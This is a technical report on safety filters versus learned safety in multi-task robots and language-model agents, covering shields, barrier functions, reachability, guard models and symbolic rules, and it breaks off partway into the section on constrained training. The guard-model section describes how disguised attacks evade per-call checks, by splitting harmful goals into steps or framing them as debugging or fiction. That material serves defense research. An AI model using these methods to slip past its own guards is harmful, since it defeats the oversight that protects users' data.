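# Separate safety filters and learned safety in agents that perform many tasks

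## Two places to put safety in an agent that does many tasks

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, picks an action, observes the result and picks again. Many agents now do whatever task a user names at run time, and their designers can put safety in two places. A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each action before the agent carries it out, then allows, changes or blocks it. *Learned safety* is safe behaviour that comes from training the agent's own decision rule, with no separate check at run time. Many systems combine the two.

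### States, actions, rewards and tasks

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. The *state* $s$ describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment, the *action* $a$ is what the agent does next, and the *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores the step. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from what the agent observes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)]$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

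A *multi-task policy* has one more input, the task $\theta$. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) let the policy choose each action using the current observation, the earlier observations and actions, and $\theta$. In their set-up, the user's task changes the reward but not how actions change the state.

This report uses two examples throughout. One is a kitchen robot arm that fetches a cup of water, a sponge or a knife on request. Its state includes the joint angles and the positions of the objects around it, and its actions are joint velocities. The other is an office agent, a language model that edits customer records through a web browser. Slutzky and colleagues built one that observes the current page as text, acts by clicking or typing, and gets a reward if the final record matches the user's request. A typical task is to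 create an account with a given name, phone number and state. The arm can injure someone or spill water on a laptop. The office agent can save private data without telling the user, or enter an obviously fake email address.

### A filter is a function, learned safety is a property

A filter $\phi$ turns a state and a proposed action into an executed action:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \phi(s,\ a_{\text{proposed}}), \qquad a_{\text{proposed}} = \pi(s;\theta).$$

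With learned safety alone there is no $\phi$, so the agent executes whatever the policy proposes, and any caution must already be in $\pi$. The policy takes the task $\theta$ as input but the filter does not, and much of the argument over the two approaches is about whether a filter can work without $\theta$.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gave the field much of its common vocabulary. The designer first defines a *failure set*, the states that the agent must never enter. An agent outside this set may still be unable to avoid entering it, as when a drone is flying at a wall too fast to turn. A *safe set* therefore contains only states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever, and the largest such set is the *maximal safe set*. A *least-restrictive filter* changes a proposed action only if that action would take the agent out of the maximal safe set.

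*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a *fallback policy* that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for replacing a rejected action. The replacement is called an *override*. The arm's fallback might be to brake, and the office agent's might be to stop and ask the user. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same scheme to language models and other general AI systems, and notes that the fallback can be any policy, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that policy will keep the system safe. This condition is hard to meet when the system's "state" includes a person reading a screen.

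Nobody can compute the least-restrictive filter exactly for most robots. The classical numerical method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues, so working filters approximate the maximal safe set or use a smaller one. Besides a correct calculation, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can actually perform, and a fallback for when the calculation fails, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). A filter lets engineers confine a general-purpose policy to a narrower range of behaviour that they have validated. Learned safety needs no second component at run time, and it can use all of the policy's inputs, including the task.

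### Designs in between

The simplest way to combine the two is to add a filter to a finished policy. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, did this in a real kitchen, where one filter checked commands from a human operator and from a learned motion policy. But because the policy was trained without the filter, it may keep proposing the same unsafe action and the filter may keep overriding it, which makes the machine jitter at the edge of the safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe earlier studies that found this "chattering". Their own method keeps the same filter in place during training and use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does the same, so the policy is overridden during training and learns to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

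How much the policy learns from an override depends on the training signal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe proposals therefore lead to the same executed action. If the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, these proposals all receive the same reward, however unsafe they were. Training then doesn't push the policy toward safer proposals, even if it does its task well.

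This matters most for designs that use a filter in training and then remove it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter, which is harmless if the filter stays. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured the effect of removing it. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles, using an ordinary reward that already included a small penalty for crashing. Some versions also trained with a filter, some with an extra safety reward that penalised proposals the filter would have to correct, and some with both. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which each version reached the goal.

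| Added in training | Filter on at run time | No filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone did worse, once the filter was removed, than the policy with no added safety at all. Nearly all the safety the policy learned came from the safety reward. Training with both the filter and the reward scored 92.7%, against 91.9% for the reward alone, a gap that chance could easily produce in 1,000 trials. The filter's contribution shows more clearly under random disturbances to the motion, where the combination scored 91.7% without a run-time filter and the safety reward alone scored 87.6%. Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because their target was a humanoid robot, whose noisy state estimates make an explicit run-time filter hard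 to use.

Another design uses a *safety critic* only during training. The critic is a learned function that estimates whether a state or action will lead to failure. In *FAITH* (2026), the critic and a backup policy help train a filter network, and only the task policy and the filter are deployed. The task policy's reward has no safety term. In methods that train one policy for both reward and safety, by contrast, each update has to balance two aims that may conflict.

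### How strong is the promise?

"Safe" can mean at least three things here, and they are far apart. The weakest promise limits an average. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to unsafe events and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is a budget. This is the usual goal of *constrained training*. Suppose that scuffing the table costs 1, injuring a hand costs 100, and the arm may spend 1 per fetch on average (ignoring the discount). A policy that scuffs the table on every fetch keeps to the budget. So does one that injures somebody once in a hundred fetches. Oh and colleagues reject average budgets for safety-critical systems on just this ground, that they can allow rare catastrophes.

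A stronger promise limits the probability of failure. With $F$ as the failure set and $\delta$ as a small number, it reads

$$\Pr(s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A safety condition that must hold "for all $t$" is much harder to satisfy than the middle level of safety in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), which is defined by a probability that applies to each constraint at each time step. An arm that is safe with probability 99% at every step, independently, has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure.

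A limit on average cost can sometimes also limit the probability of failure. If the cost is the number of failures in a fixed-length run, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the average number of failures, so keeping the average below $\delta$ keeps that chance below $\delta$ too. But the average can exceed $\delta$ even when the chance of failure does not, because a single run may contain many failures. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the two requirements as related but not equivalent.

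The strongest guarantee is that the system will never fail under any disturbance within stated bounds. It holds only inside an *operational design domain*, a stated set of operating conditions, so Hsu and colleagues call it a misinterpretation to read it as a claim of absolute safety. For the arm, these conditions might be a maximum payload, a maximum speed for people nearby and a working camera. If a child runs faster than the assumed speed, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the proof is correct. Hsu and colleagues still prefer this kind of guarantee for cars, where a statistical assessment can easily miss rare events, but accept a probabilistic one for a robot vacuum cleaner.

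Where a designer puts safety does not by itself determine how strong the guarantee is. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that limits that must hold at every step are hard to train into a policy, and that designers often enforce them from outside, using filters and other devices. But a filter whose monitor is a neural network does not provide a guarantee just because it is a filter.

### Avoiding a risk and handling one

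Slutzky and colleagues split safety into two abilities. *Risk avoidance* means staying out of states that the agent knows to be off limits. *Risk handling* means still doing the task without a large loss of reward when the environment responds differently from normal. The arm avoids a risk when it carries the cup around the laptop, and handles one when it keeps the cup upright after being bumped.

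A veto helps a lot with avoidance but little with handling, which requires a good action at the right moment. In the office experiment, if a user supplies an address that looks fake, the agent must warn the user in the step just before typing it. A filter that only blocked the typing would keep the address out of the database but leave the task unfinished. To follow the rule, the filter would have to insert the warning itself and then let the agent continue.

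### What is new: the task, the environment or the hazard

An *unseen task* is one that was not among the training tasks. Slutzky and colleagues used 30 task templates for the office agent, 24 for training and 6 for testing. A familiar template filled in with another customer's name did not count as a new task. Unseen tasks are different from unseen environments, such as another kitchen or a redesigned web form, and from unseen hazards, such as a glass door that the camera misses or a new kind of fraud.

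The line between task and environment depends partly on who draws it. The same researchers treated each target position as a separate task in their experiments with a simulated quadcopter. Yang and colleagues also varied the goal in their navigation test, along with the start and the obstacles, but treated all the variations as a single task. Their 92.7% is therefore evidence about new layouts sampled in the same way as the training layouts, not about new instructions.

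These changes affect a filter and a policy differently. A filter that keeps the arm away from people by calculating its motion should not fail just because the user asks for a spoon instead of a cup. It can fail if the arm picks up something much heavier than its model allows for, and it doesn't protect against hazards missing from the failure set. A policy with learned safety may be vulnerable to all of these changes, including the new request.

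### Rules for every task and rules for some

The rule "never hit a person" applies whatever the robot arm is fetching. According to Oh and colleagues, a designer needs to compute the filter for such a rule only once for any number of task policies, provided that the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. The second condition is harder to meet in multi-task agents, because what counts as a failure can change with the task. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate safety function for each of their humanoid's tasks, one for its distance from obstacles and another for the gap between its toe and the next stair.

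In Brunke and colleagues' kitchen, the robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. Their system queries a language model about the hazards of the held object and turns the answers into constraints for the filter. When the arm holds the cup, it must stay out of the space above the laptop, approach the laptop with caution, and not tilt the cup. A designer can still use a single filter, even though this rule looks task-dependent, by including the held object in the state. The filter then needs data on what the arm is holding, but not on why it is holding it.

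Knives are a harder case. A knife may touch bread but not a hand, and one rule can again cover that for all tasks. But if the user wants the knife put away in a drawer, it shouldn't touch the bread either. The knife, the bread and the arm can be in exactly the same positions in both cases, with only the instruction being different. The filter then has to become $\phi(s,a;\theta)$, and somebody has to make sure that it gives the right answer for instructions that no one listed in advance, which is the problem of unseen tasks that the filter seemed to avoid.

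The office agent has a milder form of the same difficulty. Its seven safety rules are worded the same for every task but require different behaviour depending on the task. For example, the agent must warn the user before filling in anything if a new contact has neither a phone number nor an email address, but immediately before saving if a record contains personal data. The student model in the experiment never saw the rules, only demonstrations by a model that followed them, so it had to infer from 24 tasks how to be cautious in the other 6.

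This raises three questions. The first, transfer, is whether safety carries over to unseen tasks better in a filter or in a policy. This question is hardest where the rules depend on the task. The second, combination, is which guarantees still hold when a designer puts parts together. For example, one constraint may require a robot arm to back away from a hand, and another may require it to keep clear of a laptop behind it. The arm may be able to satisfy either constraint alone, but have no action that satisfies both. The third, disagreement, is what happens when the filter replaces the policy's proposed action hundreds of times an hour, which the agent may or may not have learned to expect.

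## How separate filters work: shields, barrier functions, monitors and guard models

A filter needs some way to predict whether a proposed action would take a robot out of the safe set, and filters differ mostly in how they do this. A shield is computed in full before the agent starts, a control barrier function replaces the prediction with a condition on the current state, and a predictive filter runs a new simulation at every step. Filters for language-model agents mostly don't look ahead.

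### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute in advance from a finite model and a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. A learning agent opens and closes the valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

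The designer first writes these rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language G means "always" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule for the water level is

$$G(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level}<100),$$

and the rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

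Under this rule, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching rule covers opening. The method needs rules whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps, such as "the tank never overflows." It can't use "the tank is full at some point," because no finite record can prove that the tank will never fill. Software turns the rules into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events come in and enters an error state when a rule is broken.

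Next the designer supplies a finite model of how the environment can respond. The model may be coarse, but it has to include everything the real tank might do. The tank model covers the water level and the ranges of flow but omits the heater, even though the agent's reward depends on the heater. Leaving it out keeps the calculation small, because the calculation's size depends only on the rule and the model.

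The software then solves a game between the agent and the environment. The environment picks any flows the model permits, the agent picks a valve setting, and the agent loses if the automaton ever enters its error state. The software starts with all the states that break no rule and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force a loss, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which is the maximal safe set of the model. The tank's game has 602 states, and the agent can win from most of them.

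In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside the winning region, whatever the environment does next. For the tank, this produces limits that nobody specified explicitly. The agent may not open the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in, and the level must stay below 100. The agent must also keep the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it stops the inflow for three seconds, in which 3 litres can drain away.

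A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of allowed actions, or sit after the agent and replace a forbidden action with an allowed one. The second arrangement works with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. The agent cannot break the rule unless the environment first does something the model excludes. The shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and with events so far. Neither proof depends on the reward, so the same shield would also work for an agent whose task was to keep the water as hot as possible.

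### Shields that allow some risk

A strict shield can forbid too much. On a slippery floor near an edge, every step might in principle end in a fall, so the winning region may be empty. Probabilistic shields allow small risks instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest possible policy:

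$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s').$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. When no action passes, it allows the least risky ones. The software calculates every risk once, before training, and stores the results.

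Pranger and Könighofer tried this in a simulated grid world, where an agent crossing slippery tiles slides towards one side with probability 0.1 and may end up in lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shield in effect made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava, and the agent fell in only a few times during training. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal, but kept falling in. In another test, where an adversary could catch the agent, the shield treated the adversary as an opponent in a game and used a threshold of zero.

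A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. The risk figure assumes that the agent plays safe from the next step on, yet the shield lets it take another 1% risk at the next step, and another after that. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making a risk budget part of the state. With each action, the agent also decides how much of the remaining budget $q$ each possible next state receives. The shares $q'$ must satisfy

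$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s') \le q, \qquad q'(s') \ge p_{\min}(s').$$

Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 5% and its next action is equally likely to take it into the left or the right corridor. The robot may assign 8% to the left corridor and 2% to the right, which averages 5%. But if even the safest policy in the right corridor has a 3% chance of failure, that corridor must get at least 3%, which leaves at most 7% for the left. This rule keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below the original budget, both during and after training.

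The proof needs an upper bound on $p_{\min}$. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that approach it from above. Their method also assumes a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. A kitchen arm with continuously varying joint angles would have to be simplified a good deal to fit.

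### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* works directly with continuous motion. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every executed action to satisfy

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The simplest choice is a constant gain $k$ times $h$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. Near it, $h$ may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the state can't cross. For $h$ to count as a control barrier function, every state must offer at least one action that meets the condition.

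Take a robot that is driving towards a wall 0.5 m away and must stay at least 0.1 m from it. With $d$ as its distance from the wall, let

$$h = d - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $h$ shrinks at the same speed, so $\dot h = -v$. With a gain of 2 the condition becomes

$$-v \ge -2 \times 0.4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le 0.8 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter replaces it with the closest speed that meets the condition, 0.8 m/s. A proposal of 0.6 m/s would pass unchanged. The limit tightens as the robot gets closer, and at 0.3 m from the wall it is 0.4 m/s. A robot that always drove at the limit would have $h(t) = 0.4e^{-2t}$. After one second it would be about 15 cm from the wall, and it would never reach the 10 cm margin.

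In general the filter solves a small optimisation problem in each control cycle:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

For many machines $\dot h$ is linear in the action, which makes this a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. With one constraint and no limits on the motors, the solution has an explicit formula. Suppose the proposed action would move the robot at 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.8 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot curves away and keeps going instead of stopping. A designer can add a constraint for each further hazard, but several constraints may leave no permitted action.

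The gain determines how early the filter intervenes. With a gain of 5, the limit at 0.5 m is 2 m/s, so the filter would allow the proposed 1.5 m/s, and the robot would have to slow down harder later. The condition also helps the robot recover from small errors. If a bump pushes the robot 5 cm past its margin, $h$ is $-0.05$, and with a gain of 2 the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues prove that the condition draws the state back to the safe set in this way, provided that the required actions are available.

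A real robot, however, can't change its speed at once. If its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s², it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, which is 0.56 m at 1.5 m/s. A robot already travelling that fast has only 0.4 m before it reaches the margin, so the order to slow to 0.8 m/s comes too late. The mistake is in $h$, which measured distance and ignored speed. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, works out what it would do from each state, and sets $h$ to the smallest margin along the way. For the robot driving at the wall this gives

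$$h = d - 0.1 - \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

At 0.5 m and 1.5 m/s, $h$ is now about $-0.16$, which correctly classifies the robot as already unsafe. Another remedy keeps the simple distance and puts the condition on its second derivative, which the motors control.

Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part of the method. In a few systems the evasive manoeuvre has an exact formula. Otherwise engineers have to simulate it and estimate gradients numerically, which becomes demanding as the number of state variables grows. They can also search among polynomials for one that provably satisfies the conditions, but the resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary. Once they have a valid $h$, running the filter takes little computation.

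### Reachability filters

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the equation behind it, calculates the maximal safe set instead of asking the designer to guess a function. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, usually the distance to the failure set, which is negative inside that set. The *safety value* of a state is the worst margin that the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

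$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0=s.$$

If $V(s)$ is negative, no sequence of actions avoids failure. The states with $V(s)\ge 0$ form the maximal safe set. The robot at the wall can do no better than brake fully, so its safety value while it moves forward is $d-0.1-v^2/4$, the same as the barrier function built from braking. For a drone that can swerve as well as brake, a barrier function based on braking alone would classify some states as unsafe even though the drone could avoid failure by swerving.

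Nobody has to try out whole futures one by one to find $V$. With $f(s,a)$ as the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the safety value obeys a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors. In the version given by *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), it reads

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

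The worst margin from here on is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin later, and the agent picks the action that makes the worst later margin as large as possible. To guard against wind or a careless pedestrian, the designer adds an opponent who picks the most harmful disturbance $w$ within stated bounds, so $\max_a$ becomes $\max_a\min_w$. A computer can start with $V=\ell$ on a grid of states and apply the equation repeatedly, with each pass covering one more future step.

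The resulting filter is least restrictive. It passes any action that leads to a state with $V\ge 0$ and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. Oh and colleagues use this property to prove that, under their assumptions, filtering need not lower the best reward that a safe agent can reach. Unlike the barrier function with a gain of 2, a reachability filter accepts speeds up to about 1.26 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall and intervenes only at the last possible moment, with full braking. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* contrasts this abrupt switching with the smooth corrections of a quadratic program. The least restrictive filter may therefore also produce the least smooth motion.

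Grids limit the exact method to about six state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need $10^{12}$ stored values, or several terabytes. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables for positions and speeds alone, and would need $10^{28}$ values. Jang and Xiao (2026) also point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that the calculation has to start again whenever the obstacles move, and a working robot has no time for that.

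Neural networks can approximate $V$ instead. One method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time form of the equation at randomly chosen states, with no need for correct answers to copy. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives the form of its output. With $T$ as the end of the period considered and $N$ as the network, the estimate is

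$$V(s,t) = \ell(s) + (T-t)\,N(s,t),$$

which makes the estimate exactly right at time $T$. Training then works gradually backwards from there. Alternatively, a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn a safety critic by trial and error in a simulator, which suits systems that nobody can describe with equations.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. The safest action usually pushes each control to one of its limits, such as full brake or full left. Their algorithm tries each control at both limits, compares the predicted values of the resulting states, and trains a policy to copy the better choice. They tested it on problems with up to 80 state variables. They also trained a filter for model race cars that takes more than 16,000 sensor inputs, and it worked on tracks it had not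 seen and on a physical car. The new tracks changed the environment but not the task. Still, the result shows that the six-variable limit on exact solutions does not apply to useful filters.

The network's estimate lacks the proof of safety that the exact $V$ provides. If the exact $V$ of a state is $-0.02$, failure is unavoidable from there, but if the network estimates $+0.05$, the filter will let the robot drive into that state. *ConDR* (2026) notes that networks of this type match the true value only in the limit as the error in the equation goes to zero everywhere. Jang and Xiao add that a single network for many obstacle layouts can be wrong on rare layouts without any warning. Both papers use training methods that push the estimate below the true value, so that the remaining errors make the filter too cautious instead of too lenient. In Jang and Xiao's test on a simulated quadrotor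 with ten state variables, this cut collisions well below those of other learned filters.

### Predictive filters

At each step, a predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, rather than calculating a safe set in advance. It allows the action if the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.

Suppose the robot is again 0.5 m from the wall, now travelling at 1 m/s, with brakes of 2 m/s² and a filter that checks ten times a second. The policy proposes to keep going at 1 m/s. After 0.1 s the robot would be 0.4 m from the wall, or 0.3 m from its margin, and it would need 0.25 m to stop, so the filter passes the action. At the next step the policy proposes the same again. This would leave only 0.2 m before the margin, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes. The robot stops 0.15 m from the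 wall.

The filter can always brake in time because it checked at the previous step that braking would still work. This holds only if the robot starts in a safe state and the simulation is accurate. It doesn't require a map of every safe state, so predictive filters can handle more complicated machines than grid-based methods can. The drawback is that the filter must do its computation while the robot is running. Some versions simulate a fixed fallback, while others, as Oh and colleagues describe, solve an optimisation problem for the whole trajectory at every step. A poor fallback also makes the filter too restrictive. If the only fallback is braking, the filter will stop a car that could easily have steered around the obstacle. Stopping isn't always a safe end to the simulation either, since a stationary arm can still be in the path of a trolley.

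### Monitors that hand over control

The filters described so far can correct a single action and then return control to the policy. A simpler arrangement pairs a complicated policy with a short, well-tested controller and uses a *run-time monitor* to switch between them. The kitchen arm might run a large neural policy until a person comes too close, then switch to a controller that stops it.

Choosing when to switch is the hard part. Suppose the arm moves at up to 1 m/s, a person walks towards it at up to 1.5 m/s, the monitor checks every 0.1 s, and the arm takes 0.3 s to slow to a stop. In the worst case, the two get 0.25 m closer between checks. While the arm slows down, it travels another 0.15 m and the person another 0.45 m. So the monitor has to switch at a distance of at least 0.85 m, plus an allowance for measurement error. If it returns control as soon as the person is 0.86 m away,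 the arm may alternate between the two controllers, so designers usually require a larger distance before switching back.

A monitor can also detect broken assumptions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield tracks the environment model step by step, and an observation the model rules out shows that the model is wrong. If the tank gains 3 litres in a second when the model allows at most 2, the proof no longer applies, even though the water level may be fine. An alarm at that point gives the operator a chance to act before the tank overflows.

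### Guard models for language agents

The office agent has no equation of motion that a filter could use to calculate its future behavior, so most filters for such agents judge one request or one tool call at a time. A *tool call* is a structured instruction to other software, such as a command to save a contact with a given name and address.

A *guard model* is a separate model, often a language model, that uses examples or written instructions to assess proposed calls. It takes the call, the user's request and perhaps the earlier conversation as input, and returns a verdict or a score. The surrounding software blocks the call if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful calls but also more harmless ones.

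Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarbor*, show how such a score can arise. Their system turns the user's request into a list of numbers, treats it as a point in space, and measures its distance $d_H$ from a learned centre of harmful requests and $d_B$ from a centre of harmless ones. The harm score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{-d_H}}{e^{-d_H}+e^{-d_B}}.$$

A point halfway between the harmful and harmless centres scores 0.5, and a point 1 unit from the harmful centre and 3 from the harmless one scores 0.88. Clearly harmless requests take a fast path, while ambiguous ones go to a language model along with the stored rules that best fit the case. Each rule combines a prohibition drawn from harmful examples with an exemption drawn from similar harmless ones, so that a legitimate request isn't refused merely because it resembles an attack.

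Liu and colleagues generate disguised attacks to find rules that cover more than the obvious ones. Some attacks split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, some present the request as an urgent debugging check, and others place it in a story or a lesson. Splitting the goal exploits a basic weakness of judging calls one at a time. For example, looking up a customer, copying the record and sending an email may each be fine, but together they may leak data. A harm score covers only what the model learned to associate with harm, unlike a robot's safety value, which by definition covers the whole future.

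The score comes from distances in a learned space, and no theorem connects 0.88 with the chance that someone gets hurt, so it isn't a failure probability like the one a probabilistic shield uses. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such guards inductive because they generalise from examples. These guards can make bad actions rarer, but they can't rule any of them out.

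### Symbolic rules for language agents

Ordinary program code can rule some actions out. Hong and colleagues call this approach *symbolic*, and describe six types of check, which they illustrate with an airline's customer-service agent:

- Before the agent cancels a ticket, code verifies that the ticket belongs to the user who asked.
- Code rejects any output that is neither a correctly formed tool call nor a message to the user.
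- No other tool works until the user has logged in.
- Information about other passengers never reaches the agent.
- The system itself asks the user to confirm a cancellation, instead of relying on the agent to ask.
- After a cancellation, the user sees a fixed summary, not text that the agent wrote.

The login rule is a small shield. Its automaton has two states, before and after login, and allows different actions in each. Building it doesn't require solving a game, because the agent can never reach a position where it is forced to break the rule. Blocking an action also disrupts a language agent less than a robot, because the language agent receives an error message and can try something else, while a robot heading for a wall needs a good replacement action at once.

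Hong and colleagues examined how many of the safety and security requirements in three test suites such checks could enforce. The suites cover customer service, an in-car voice assistant, and an assistant that works with medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%, and all but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, mostly of the arguments in a tool call. The share varied from 17 of 18 requirements for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. The original medical test had no such requirements, so Hong and colleagues had language models write them. Simple code can therefore do more than many agent designers assume, but the 74% isn't an estimate for agents in general.

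The remaining requirements concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, and common sense. Under one, the agent may not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably detect such a request. A designer could instead block the compensation tool until the user types the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but the tool would stay blocked for a user who writes "I want my money back".

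The office agent's rules divide in the same way. Code can confirm that someone has approved a record containing a phone number before the agent saves it. A guard model is better suited to judging whether an email address looks fake. The check for contacts with neither a phone number nor an email address needs information about the task, because the agent has to give its warning before it fills in anything, when both fields are always empty. The check must therefore use the user's request to determine whether either field will be filled in.

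Hong and colleagues ran into this problem on a larger scale. Of 80 published safety and security tests for language agents, they found only seven with requirements precise enough to verify. Five of these have rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concern agents with a fixed range of work. The other two have rules for single tasks, such as asking permission before clicking a particular button. Such rules have to be written anew for each task. Few users would write them by hand, and if a model writes them, the guarantee depends on that model. A check on one tool also fails to protect data that a general-purpose agent can reach through a command line.

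A guard model's main advantage over code is that it can read any instruction, including one nobody anticipated. Whether it judges correctly has to be tested. In the table, "only if the rule does" means that the filter needs to know the task only where the safety rule changes from task to task.

| Mechanism | Information it needs | Guarantee | Cost at run time | Needs the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
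| Shield | Finite model and formal rule | No violation while the model holds | Very low, a table lookup | Only if the rule does |
| Probabilistic shield | Finite model with probabilities | Limit on risk per action, or per run if the state includes a budget | Low, after heavy computation in advance | Only if the rule does |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid $h$ | State stays in the safe set, if the motors can deliver the required actions | Low, one small optimisation per cycle | Only if the rule does |
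| Exact reachability filter | Equations of motion, failure set, bounds on disturbances | Safety from every state where it is possible, up to the accuracy of the grid | Low, but a new calculation when obstacles change | Only if the rule does |
| Learned reachability filter | Equations or a simulator, and training | None from training alone | Low, a few network evaluations | Only if the rule does |
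| Predictive filter | Accurate simulator and a working fallback | Safety from states where the fallback works | High, a simulation or optimisation per step | Only if the rule does |
| Switching monitor | Measurable warning sign and a trusted controller | Safety if the switch comes early enough | Very low | Only if the rule does |
| Guard model | Examples or written instructions, and the context | None, though harmful actions may become rarer | High if a language model judges each call, low for a small classifier | Usually, as part of the context |
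| Symbolic rules | Precise rules and control over every tool | No violation of the coded rules | Very low for simple checks | Only if the rule does |

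## How safety is trained into the policy together with the task

Because a multi-task policy receives the task as an input, developers can try to teach it a different kind of caution for each task. Robotics researchers mostly do this by penalizing unsafe behaviour during training, while developers of language agents rely more on examples and written rules.

### A price on unsafe behaviour

To maximise the expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ while keeping the expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ within the budget $d$, constrained training usually puts both into one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

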